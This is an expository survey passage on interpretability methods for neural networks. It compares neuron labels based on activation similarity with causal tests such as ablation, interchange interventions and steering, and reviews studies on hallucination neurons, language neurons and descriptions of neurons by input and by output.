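Removing another neuron cut overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on 5s by 5.7 points. The damaged network might simply predict "5" more often, so the gain doesn't establish that the neuron had been interfering with 5s. Counting how often the network wrongly predicts "5" would test this.

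Three kinds of control make a causal claim more convincing. The first is to remove the same number of random neurons from the same layer, because removing almost any neurons may do some damage and some layers are more fragile than others. Ideally, the random neurons are about as active as the chosen ones. Dai and colleagues used random neurons as a control in their editing test, but not when they set neurons' activations to zero or doubled them.

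Testing a model on unrelated tasks shows whether the damage from erasing neurons is specific. Dai and colleagues erased the 20 neurons most often linked to birthplaces and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. It rose by 107% for birthplaces and 1% for other kinds of fact. The damage was less specific for places of work, where the increases were 141% and 10%.

A single set of random neurons may or may not happen to include an important one. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices) shows how much of the effect is due to chance.

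### Hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a very small set of neurons predicts when a language model will hallucinate (give a false answer as if it were true) and helps cause the hallucination. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model.

They asked each model the same question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. Then they trained a probe on the activations of 348,160 neurons to distinguish the two groups, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights, between two and nine per experiment, were the "hallucination neurons".

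The probes did predict wrong answers. On trivia questions, the probe for Gemma ranked a randomly chosen wrong case above a right one 81% of the time, and on biomedical questions 97%. To find out whether the selected neurons are special, Cavus and colleagues propose five steps:

| Step | Warning sign | Result for Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlate the chosen neurons with all others | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set | 19 of 22 do |
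| Repeat the selection on resampled data | The sets have an average IoU below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Use a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons | Fewer than half of the chosen neurons still rank at the top | 0% to 25% |
| Switch off random neurons in the same layers | They have the same effect | Accuracy of 48.2%, compared with 47.2% for the chosen neurons |
| Repeat the selection on other datasets and models | The sets hardly overlap | Pairs of datasets share 4, 1 and 0 neurons |

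The first three results have a common cause. If two neurons have nearly identical activations, the probe needs only one of them, and a small change in the data can change which one it uses. The chosen neurons are therefore examples from larger groups of similar neurons. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets, yet a probe trained on one dataset could predict which answers were wrong on the others. Information about errors must therefore be spread over many neurons. One neuron in layer 16 recurred across two datasets and both models, and Cavus and colleagues suggest testing it by itself.

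They interpret the fourth step as support for a causal effect. Switching off nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and their statistical test found this unlikely to be chance. But the test compared switching off the chosen neurons with no intervention, not with switching off random ones. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so only 1 percentage point of the 2.4-point drop, or about five questions in 500, is specific to the chosen set.

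The direction of the effect is also a problem. If these neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should have made the answers more accurate, but accuracy fell. This may be because this version of the selection kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including any whose activity predicts right answers. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that general damage could also explain the fall, since they did not test whether the intervention harmed unrelated abilities. Their results are much stronger evidence that hallucination neurons predict errors than that they cause them.

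### How many runs does a causal claim need?

Even a well-controlled effect is an estimate from a limited number of runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an average over two choices, the inputs and the interventions, and calculates how precisely researchers know that average. For runs that each give a score between 0 and 1, the simplest calculation is the earlier margin formula for a label's accuracy, solved for the number of runs n. A margin of ε with confidence 1 − δ takes at most

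n = ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

A margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 runs, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400. With 500 questions, the margin is about 0.06, much larger than the effects in the hallucination study. Cavus and colleagues could still detect a small change because they compared the model with and without the intervention on the same questions. Asiaee recommends such paired comparisons because they cancel out most of the variation between questions.

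The formula assumes that researchers fix the number of runs in advance. But they often check the result after 100 runs, stop if it looks good and continue if it is unclear, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee uses confidence intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. A simple version of these intervals doesn't account for how much the scores vary, so it needs many runs. Another version narrows faster when the scores are similar and needs far fewer.

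Asiaee compared the simple and better confidence intervals on GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Asiaee corrupted the prompt, restored the normal activations of 13 attention heads, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. The average was 97%. Showing with 95% confidence that the average was at least 90% took 1,875 runs with the simple intervals and 102 with the better ones.

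Searching through many neurons takes more runs, just as searching through many candidate labels does. With δ divided by the 3,072 neurons in a layer, a margin of 0.05 requires about 2,340 runs per neuron, or 7.2 million for the layer. Choosing a few candidates on one set of inputs and testing them on another takes fewer runs.

The result of a causal test also depends on which interventions it averages over. In a network that recognises digits, Asiaee replaced the 512 neurons of one layer with a reduced set of 256, then swapped activations from other pictures into both the original and the reduced network and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Either figure would be misleading if reported without the chance of a swap.

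Asiaee notes that these guarantees apply to the chosen measure and don't show that it captures the right mechanism. With enough runs, Dai and colleagues could have measured the 29% fall as precisely as they liked, but that wouldn't have shown whether the neurons were storing the fact, passing it on or making a particular word more likely.

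## Are the neurons that match a concept the ones the network uses?

Researchers can rank the neurons in a layer by how well each one matches a concept, or by how much intervening on each one changes the network's behavior. If the two rankings agreed, the similarity-based one would be enough, and it takes far less computation. Studies that applied both kinds of test to the same neurons have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different kinds of match and different effects of intervening.

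### Class-selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used the classes of an image classifier as the concepts. They scored how strongly each unit responds to one class more than to the rest:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and m₀ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on trucks and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that only trucks activate scores 1.

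Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test pictures rose. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095). In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing others. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a large ImageNet classifier, selective units were again no more important than the rest. They concluded that selective units may even harm a network, and that methods based on studying them may mislead.

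Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they tested selectivity only for classes, so their result may not hold for other kinds of concept. If it did, a good label from Network Dissection would be no reason to think that a unit matters. Class selectivity is a narrow kind of match. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so a unit with an activation of 1 on every animal and 0 on every vehicle is a perfect animal detector, but its mean activation on the other nine classes (m₀) is 5/9 and its selectivity is only 0.29. The score also ignores how large the activations are. A unit that averages 0.003 on trucks and 0 elsewhere has the maximum selectivity of 1, although removing it would probably change nothing.

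Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 200 test pictures per class, that is 76 pictures out of 73,000, which is why the overall figure barely moved. Removing a waterfall unit cost 50 points on waterfalls. More than half the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. (The ski-resort ablations of 2020 found the same pattern for groups of units.)

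The largest of 365 drops will look serious even if the damage is random, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control. They randomly rotated the layer's axes, as in Network Dissection, and removed the resulting mixtures one at a time. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing real units did.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter no more than others for overall accuracy, and if anything less. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the class it affected most. A unit's IoU with a visual concept also predicted this damage, though less well than selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units for concepts such as "bed" contribute to many classes. They then tried to predict from a unit's concept scores which class its removal would hurt most. A predictor trained on three copies of the network was right for 39% of the units in two other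 copies, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. The scores therefore contain a lot of information about how the network uses a unit, but the predictor still chose the wrong class for most units.

The two sets of results are compatible because a unit can be important for recognizing youth hostels but unimportant for a score that averages over 365 classes. The damage per class is more informative for someone who wants to know what a particular unit does.

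### Training a network to be less selective

Removing a unit shows only what happens to a network that training has already adapted to that unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, wanted to know whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

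A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, ordinary training produced an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. A moderate penalty reduced selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of about 0.12 and fell further under stronger penalties. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested.

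The penalty could shift selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixtures, and found that the penalty reduced their selectivity too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same regardless of the penalty. Zhou and colleagues' evidence for selective units is strongest near the output, and their bed unit is in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In these late layers, a network trained with the penalty may still separate the classes, but through mixtures of units rather than single ones.

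Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is a claim about what networks can learn. An ordinary network may still rely on its selective units, even if it could have learned to perform well without them. The ablations are more relevant evidence for an auditor, who examines a network that has already been trained.

Other findings suggest that selectivity is not always harmful. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues that confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single ablations but found selectivity mildly beneficial when researchers removed many units together. One would expect this if redundant units can compensate for each other's removal. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for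 learning during the first passes through the training data. It also cites follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks, while less selective ones were more robust to natural disturbances to the image.

### An audit of GPT-4's explanations

None of these units had a written label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied both kinds of test to the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues drew 300 explanations at random from about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which were among the method's best.

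They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. To find text that fits but leaves the neuron inactive, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 fitting words or phrases and write a sentence around each. To find text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit, they searched a large corpus for activating text and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fits. They checked the resulting sentences by hand.

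Precision averaged 0.64, so the neuron was inactive on about a third of the text that fitted its explanation. Recall averaged 0.50, so half of the text that activated the neuron didn't fit. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues assigned explanations to neurons at random, the F1 score was 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations contain information about the neurons. Within the sample, simulation scores had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1 scores. All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which weakens this as evidence against the simulation score.

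The test was strict because it counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, whereas GPT-4 wrote the explanations from the excerpts that activate each neuron most. Weak activations that GPT-4 never saw may account for some of the missing recall.

Other errors are less excusable. A neuron with the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was about as active on words for big changes as on words for small ones. A neuron with the label "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on". In most of the cases that Huang and colleagues inspected, though, the neuron responded to some coherent concept unrelated to the explanation, as a polysemantic neuron would.

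With top-and-random sampling, an explanation that is too broad can still get a high simulation score. Here the score came from only ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. These may well include no text that fits the explanation but leaves the neuron inactive.

### Interchange interventions

So far the audit concerned only what the neurons encode. To test use, Huang and colleagues needed tasks whose answer depends on the concept in the explanation. One is to complete "The year after 2023 is", which the model should continue with "2024". An interchange intervention then takes three steps:

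1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", with the neuron set to the recorded value.
3. Check whether the answer is now "2001", the right answer for the source prompt.

If the neuron carries the year from the prompt to the answer, the model should output "2001" after the swap. If it outputs "2024" or anything else, the neuron doesn't carry the year, at least not by itself. The swap succeeds only if the model gives the expected answer, and the share of prompt pairs that succeed is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Causal mediation analysis uses the same swap but measures any shift in the output probabilities.

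Huang and colleagues built tasks for six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time and plurals. In one task GPT-2 XL converts miles to kilometres, in another it names a country's capital, and in a third it chooses a pronoun for a named person. They used only tasks that the model already solved, and they tested each task with 256 pairs of prompts.

They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the right way. So they swapped groups, from the top 1% of the neurons up to all of them, and compared three ways of choosing the group:

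- at random;
- by explanation, starting with the neurons whose GPT-4 explanations matched the concept with the highest scores;
- by correlation, starting with the neurons that were most active on the concept's words in the test prompts and least active on other words.

The neurons chosen by correlation did far better than those chosen by explanation, which did about as well as random ones. The explanations beat chance only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still about 1,280 neurons, so we can't infer much about any one of them from this result.

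### Bad labels or bad evidence?

Choosing neurons by correlation is itself a similarity-based method, since it requires only a record of when each neuron is active and no intervention. Its success means that the activations contained good evidence about which neurons the model uses, and that GPT-4's labels did not preserve it. If Huang and colleagues had compared the explanations only with random neurons, they could easily have blamed the activations instead of the labels.

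The comparison was not quite even, because Huang and colleagues calculated the correlations on the test prompts, while GPT-4 had seen excerpts of general text. A neuron's behaviour on such excerpts may not predict its behaviour on "The year after 2000 is", so part of the gap could come from the choice of probing dataset. Ranking the neurons by their correlation on general text, and then swapping them in the same tasks, would show how much of the gap comes from the dataset.

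The interventions are also arguably too strict a test of a label. "Years" would perfectly describe a neuron whose activation is exactly 1 on every year and 0 on everything else. But swapping the neuron's value for 2000 with its value for 2023 would change nothing, so it would fail every time. To pass, a neuron has to distinguish one year from another. This may be part of why single neurons failed, but it doesn't excuse the explanations, because the same requirement applied to the neurons chosen by correlation.

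Antverg and Belinkov had already seen something similar with grammar, where a plain difference in average activations found more of the neurons the model uses than rankings that relied on a probe. In both studies, the method closest to the raw activations best identified the neurons the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov also found that the quality of a probe can hide the quality of a ranking. In some of their 156 test settings, one type of probe was more accurate with neurons in random or even reversed order than another type was with the neurons its own ranking put first.

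### Language neurons

Working directly from the activations doesn't help if the method discards most of the information in them. Researchers who study multilingual models look for neurons specific to one language. A common method, LAPE, counts how often each neuron's activation is above zero in each language and picks the neurons whose rates differ most between languages.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) sets such neurons to zero in Llama 2 7B. For comparison, it also zeroes equally large sets of random neurons, and sets chosen by how much each neuron contributes to the output, estimated by tracing the output back through the network. Each column of the table gives accuracy on a test in one language after removing the neurons selected for that language.

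| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chosen by LAPE | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Chosen by contribution | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |
| Random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

In all three languages, changing the neurons chosen by activation rate did less damage than changing random ones. One possible reason is that a random set includes neurons that the model needs in every language.

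Removing the neurons chosen by contribution did much more damage in English and Vietnamese. Accuracy on the Vietnamese test, which has four possible answers per question, fell to the level of guessing. For Chinese, the method did less damage than random removal, although Le and Li describe it as consistently ahead of the alternatives. The Vietnamese neurons also weren't very specific to Vietnamese, since removing them lowered English accuracy to 35.2%, almost as far as removing the English neurons did. Some of the method's advantage is built in, because it selects neurons for their estimated effect on the output and the experiment then measures that effect.

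The weakness of LAPE could lie in activations as such or in reducing them to "above zero" and "not above zero". *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) provides a good test, because it replaces LAPE with a measure that also uses nothing but activations. In the models it studies, neurons often have slightly negative activations. Suppose one stays near −0.2 on English text and near −0.05 on everything else. LAPE would treat it as inactive in every language, although its activation reveals at once whether the text is English. The new measure compares the full range of activations in two languages A and B:

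overlap = ∫ min(p_A(v), p_B(v)) dv

Here p_A(v) is the probability density of the activation v in language A. An overlap of 1 means the activations are distributed identically, and 0 means they share no values. For each neuron, the method divides the languages into two groups that overlap as little as possible, then keeps the neurons with the least overlap.

The experiment replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average on text in the other languages and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the new method's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the intended language as replacing LAPE's neurons when tested on Wikipedia, and 5.4 times as much on a second collection of text. Replacing LAPE's English neurons caused no measurable damage to English, but replacing the new method's did. Between 63% and 72% of the new method's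 English neurons had a negative average activation on English text, so LAPE could not find them.

The two methods chose some of the same neurons, which allows a further comparison. The third column gives the rise in prediction error (the model's average loss) on Wikipedia text in the intended language, and the last column gives the ratio of that rise to the rise in the other languages.

| Neurons selected by | Number | Damage to the intended language | Ratio to damage elsewhere |
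| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 203 |
| The new method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 75 |
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 5 |

The neurons that only LAPE selected are the most numerous, but disabling them does the least damage. Disabling the neurons that both measures selected has the effect most specific to the language.

The damage from the intervention depends far more on which neurons are moved than on how far they are moved. The new method selects neurons with a large gap between languages, and the intervention pushes each neuron across that gap, so pushing any neuron that far might do as much damage. To check, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This caused average damage of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, and the random neurons did no more damage in the intended language than in the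 others.

Chinese was again the exception. The new method found almost no neurons specific to Chinese alone, but 232 that separate Chinese and Japanese from the other five languages, and changing these damaged the model's performance in both. If Llama 2 is organised similarly, it has almost no Chinese-only neurons for Le and Li to find, which could explain why their Chinese set had so little effect.

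### Which neuron comes first?

Language neurons come in sets of hundreds, but Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared similarity-based and causal rankings of individual neurons in five open models. The task was to copy an internet address or a website's name from a record in the prompt. They first used ablation to find the attention heads that the task depends on, then treated each number in a head's output as a neuron.

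The causal ranking was by how far the right answer's log-probability fell when they set the neuron to zero. The similarity-based ranking was by information gain, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the type of prompt:

information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(b) · H(Y | b)

Y records whether the prompt is a retrieval question or an ordinary one, b is which of eight ranges the activation falls in, and H measures uncertainty in bits. With equal numbers of the two types of prompt, H(Y) is 1 bit. The gain is 1 for a neuron whose activation always identifies the prompt type and 0 for a neuron whose activation is unrelated to it.

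The rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models. In three, the top-ranked neurons were different but in the same head, and in one they were in different heads. These counts slightly overstate the agreement, because in one of the three models there was only one head left to choose from.

Ranking first is a demanding standard, though. In four of the models, the neuron that mattered most under ablation also distinguished retrieval prompts from others almost perfectly, ranking a random retrieval prompt above a random other prompt at least 96.9% of the time. If several neurons carry nearly the same signal, as Kadir and colleagues suggest, a tiny difference determines which one ranks first. The disagreement is clearer in the fifth model, Qwen3-8B, where the top neuron under ablation scored only 66.5%, no better than random neurons, although the whole head separated the prompts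 perfectly.

Kadir and colleagues then tested the same neurons on address records from another source, mixed with trivia questions. Classifiers built on whole heads still ranked the prompts correctly at least 97.1% of the time. Those built on the single best neuron fell below 50% in three of the five models. One neuron that had been perfect on the original data dropped to 28.5%, so it ranked the prompts wrongly more often than not. A neuron can pass an ablation test and match a concept perfectly on one dataset, yet fail to detect that concept on another.

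### Overlap in reasoning

Similarity scores can also compare two runs of the same model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five open language models answer questions twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. They recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the point of answering, then used IoU and two other measures to score how much the features from the two runs overlapped. If the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its direct answer, the runs should share the features that produce that answer.

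The overlap was generally high. Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared features mattered by removing them from the direct run and measuring how far the probability of the answer dropped. Across questions, the correlation between the overlap and the size of the drop was negligible to weak, and in some early layers it was negative. When the overlap was above its median, the drop was above its own median 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

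Removing the shared features still lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of features active only in the direct run, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. Whether a feature was shared therefore helped predict whether it mattered, although the amount of overlap between two runs did not help predict how much the answer depended on the shared features. IoU counts every shared feature equally, so if the answer depends mostly on a few of them, adding or losing others changes the score but has little effect on the answer.

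### When should the two rankings agree?

A rough formula makes the mixed results less puzzling. For a small change, the effect of removing a neuron on input x is about

effect ≈ f(x) · g(x)

where f(x) is the neuron's activation and g(x) is how much the output changes for each unit of activation. Similarity-based methods measure only f. Most of them also ignore its scale, since multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten leaves its correlation with a concept unchanged. Two neurons can therefore match "bed" equally well while one has a hundred times the effect of the other.

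The rankings should agree when g is similar for all the neurons, or when training has tied g to the concept. The second condition is plausible close to a classifier's output. If a unit is active only on waterfalls, training can reduce the error by giving that unit a large weight in the "waterfall" score, and Zhou and colleagues found large, specific damage in such a layer. The concept also has to matter for the output being measured. For the bed unit, g is large for the "bedroom" score and close to zero for most of the other 364 scores, so averaging over all the classes will hide the unit's effect on "bedroom".

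Agreement between similarity-based and causal methods also depends on using comparable inputs and the whole range of activations. In the GPT-2 audit, the correlations came from the same prompts as the interventions and predicted their effects well. GPT-4's explanations, which came from different text and mainly from strong activations, did not predict the effects of interventions well. We should expect less agreement for single neurons than for groups, because when many neurons contribute to the same function, each may have little effect alone, however well it matches the concept.

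Similarity is therefore more useful for choosing which neurons to test than for replacing the test. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recommends finding the units that a feature drives strongly, then ablating or altering them. If the information is spread across many units, the paper suggests changing that information across the whole layer instead. Selecting neurons first can greatly reduce the number to test, but the rejected neurons are never tested. For example, using LAPE to choose candidates in Llama 3.1 8B would have excluded most of the neurons that matter for English.

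## Can one description cover both what activates a neuron and what it does?

An accurate description of what activates a neuron can still give the wrong idea of its effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Someone who wanted the model to write more about business might raise the feature's activation, but the model would then write more about war. This is because the feature promotes the concept of war in texts about business or society, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

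Such mismatches should be common in language models. A neuron has input weights, which determine what activates it, and separate output weights, which determine what it adds to the input of later layers. The model's task is to predict the next word, which is often unlike the words before it. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a feature that is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs, and mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label that mentioned only "on" would be true but would leave out what the feature does.

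Most research has looked only at inputs. Feldhus and Kopf list 19 studies that evaluate descriptions, three of which test them against the model's output. People who steer models also tend to choose features by the text that activates them, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) notes that this can make steering less effective.

### Three sources of evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence about a neuron or feature, using GPT-4o mini to write a description from each. The usual kind is the text that activates the neuron most, as in OpenAI's work on GPT-2. The other two kinds concern the neuron's effect on the model's output.

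Vocabulary projection uses the neuron's output weights. To score a token as a possible next token, a language model multiplies its final activations by a list of weights for that token and adds up the products. Vocabulary projection does the same with the neuron's output weights v in place of the final activations:

s = W · LayerNorm(v)

W is a table with one row of weights per token, and s holds one score per token. LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies just before this step. Ignoring the rescaling, suppose v is (2, −1) and the rows of W are (0.9, −0.4) for "war", (0.1, 0.1) for "table" and (−0.5, 0.3) for "peace". The scores are then 2.2, 0.1 and −1.3, so the neuron promotes "war" and suppresses "peace". GPT-4o mini receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

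This calculation estimates the neuron's effect, but it is not an intervention, because it doesn't involve changing an activation and running the network. It treats the neuron's output as if it went straight to the end of the model, ignoring what the layers in between do with it. This probably explains why descriptions from vocabulary projection did worse on the output in early layers than in later ones. The scores also assume a positive activation. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be negative, in which case the neuron in the example would suppress "war".

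Steering involves an intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then ran it again with the neuron's activation forced to a chosen value. They averaged the change in each token's score and gave GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens with the highest averages and the 20 with the lowest.

### A test for inputs and a test for outputs

For the input test, another language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. Each sentence is scored by the neuron's strongest activation in it, and the description passes if the first five have the higher average score. A meaningless description of a neuron would pass about half the time, because the two averages almost never tie. It would pass less often for an autoencoder feature, which is exactly zero on most text, so both averages are often zero, and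 a tie counts as a failure.

For the output test, the researchers have the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while they steer the feature. They use two positive and two negative strengths, which gives 12 short texts. They produce two more sets of 12 by steering two random features, and adjust the strengths so that each feature changes the model's predictions by a similar amount. A judge, also GPT-4o mini, reads the description and picks the set that fits it best. Guessing would be right one time in three. A vague description can pass, because it only has to fit the feature's texts better than it fits those of two random features.

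The table shows input scores for 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the base version of the model, it shows both scores for features from autoencoders trained on the layers that contain such neurons. The margins of error are below 2 points for the neurons and about 3 points for the features.

| Source of the description | Neurons, input test | Features, input test | Features, output test |
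| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activating text | 85.6% | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Steering | 74.0% | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All the evidence in one prompt | 86.2% | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Three descriptions joined together | 84.9% | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Activating text was clearly the best single source for the input test. Transluce's descriptions of the same neurons, each chosen from many candidates by a simulator's score, scored higher, at 89.8%. On the output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that vocabulary projection and steering generally beat activating text. These differences are within the margins of error for the features in the table, but the lead was clearer for features of the numbers that Gemma-2 2B passes between layers, where vocabulary projection scored 56.5% and activating text 49.2%.

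Neuron descriptions scored much lower on the output test than on the input test, reaching at most about 50%. If every description either identified the right texts or left the judge to guess, a score of 50% would mean that only a quarter of the descriptions were informative, because the judge would guess correctly on a third of the rest. One possible reason for the low scores is that a single neuron only slightly changes what the model writes. The test is also noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge.

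The paper concludes that combined descriptions are best on both tests. This holds for the features, but the two ways of combining have different strengths. Joining the three finished descriptions gave the best output score, but its input score was 39.1%, compared with 62.7% for putting all the evidence in one prompt. A likely reason is that a joined description doesn't show the model writing the test sentences which part is about inputs. Given "business competition; war", the model may write about war, which does not activate the feature. For neurons, combining evidence barely changed the input score. It would be clearer to keep two descriptions, one labeled for inputs and one for outputs.

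Using a better model to write descriptions doesn't make up for missing evidence about the output. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two tests to autoencoder features from six layers across three models. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 as the writer of Neuronpedia's descriptions raised the input score by 13 points on average and the output score by only 3. He, Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to write descriptions directly from the direction that a feature adds to the activations of the model being explained. The training rewarded only descriptions that led to text activating the feature, yet the resulting descriptions had the highest output score in five of the six layers. Access to the output direction may have helped.

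### How often do the two descriptions agree?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions, one from activating text and one from vocabulary projection, for each of 100 autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B. They sorted the pairs by hand:

- 41% were similar;
- in 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description;
- in 23%, the two described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, as with business and war;
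- 13% had no clear relation.

The comparison used descriptions that had passed both tests, so these figures don't show how often descriptions agree for features in general. Sorting the pairs also takes judgment. One pair in the "no clear relation" group consists of "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events" and a description about self-reflection and purpose. Both are so vague that they might not reflect a relation that exists.

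Still, words that a feature promotes can help find text that activates it. The researchers took 1,850 features that had never been active on Neuronpedia's text and built about 1,600 prompts for each from its output descriptions and tokens. At least one of a feature's prompts activated it for 62% of the features taken from activations between layers and 9% of those taken from inside the layers. Often a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Testing the same number of random prompts would show how much the descriptions helped.

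### One neuron that helps name capitals

The neuron that can switch Llama's answer from "Austin" to "Texas" also has a label that covers only what activates it. The label, the word "is" near mentions of state capitals, describes the position just before the answer but not the neuron's effect on the answer.

Arora and colleagues found the neuron by its effect. For the question about Dallas, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the model's leading answers and kept the 257 that contributed most. From these they chose 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Such changes could alter the model's top answer for every group except "state", whose labels fit the question just as well. They also tested the capital neuron by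 itself because it had the largest estimated contribution in the "say a capital" group.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier audit of GPT-4's labels, which tested a different kind of effect. The audit found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that could produce the expected answer when researchers swapped its activation. Suppose we take the capital neuron's activation from a question about Chicago and put it into the question about Dallas. Both questions ask for a capital, so the neuron probably has a similar activation on both, and the answer would stay "Austin". The neuron affects what kind of answer the model gives, not which state it is about. Swapping activations between a question that asks for a capital and one that asks for a state would be a fairer test.

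Another difference is that the audit chose neurons by their labels, whereas Arora and colleagues chose them by their estimated effects and read the labels afterwards. Their intervention was also less restricted, since doubling an activation may give a neuron values it rarely has. The result shows that a single neuron can have a strong, understandable effect, but it isn't evidence that such neurons are common, because this one was the strongest in its group on a task chosen for its clear steps.

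### Writing the two descriptions separately

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a newer system that writes one description of inputs and another of outputs. They built it partly because the usual evidence is too local. Top-activating text shows where a neuron is active but not which earlier words caused the activation, and vocabulary projection suggests only how the neuron affects the next word, not what it does further on.

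In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time, so most of these effects reached the prediction through later layers.

ADAG uses gradients to calculate two lists for each neuron and prompt:

input contribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

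output contribution to candidate j = f · ∂yⱼ/∂f

Here xᵢ is the vector that represents token i, f is the neuron's activation, and yⱼ is the score of a possible next token j. The first list shows which words in the prompt caused the activation, and the second shows which possible answers the neuron made more or less likely. Like other scores based on gradients, both are estimates.

The system then groups neurons whose lists are similar. It combines the similarity of two neurons' inputs, a, with the similarity of their outputs, b, by taking the harmonic mean:

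similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

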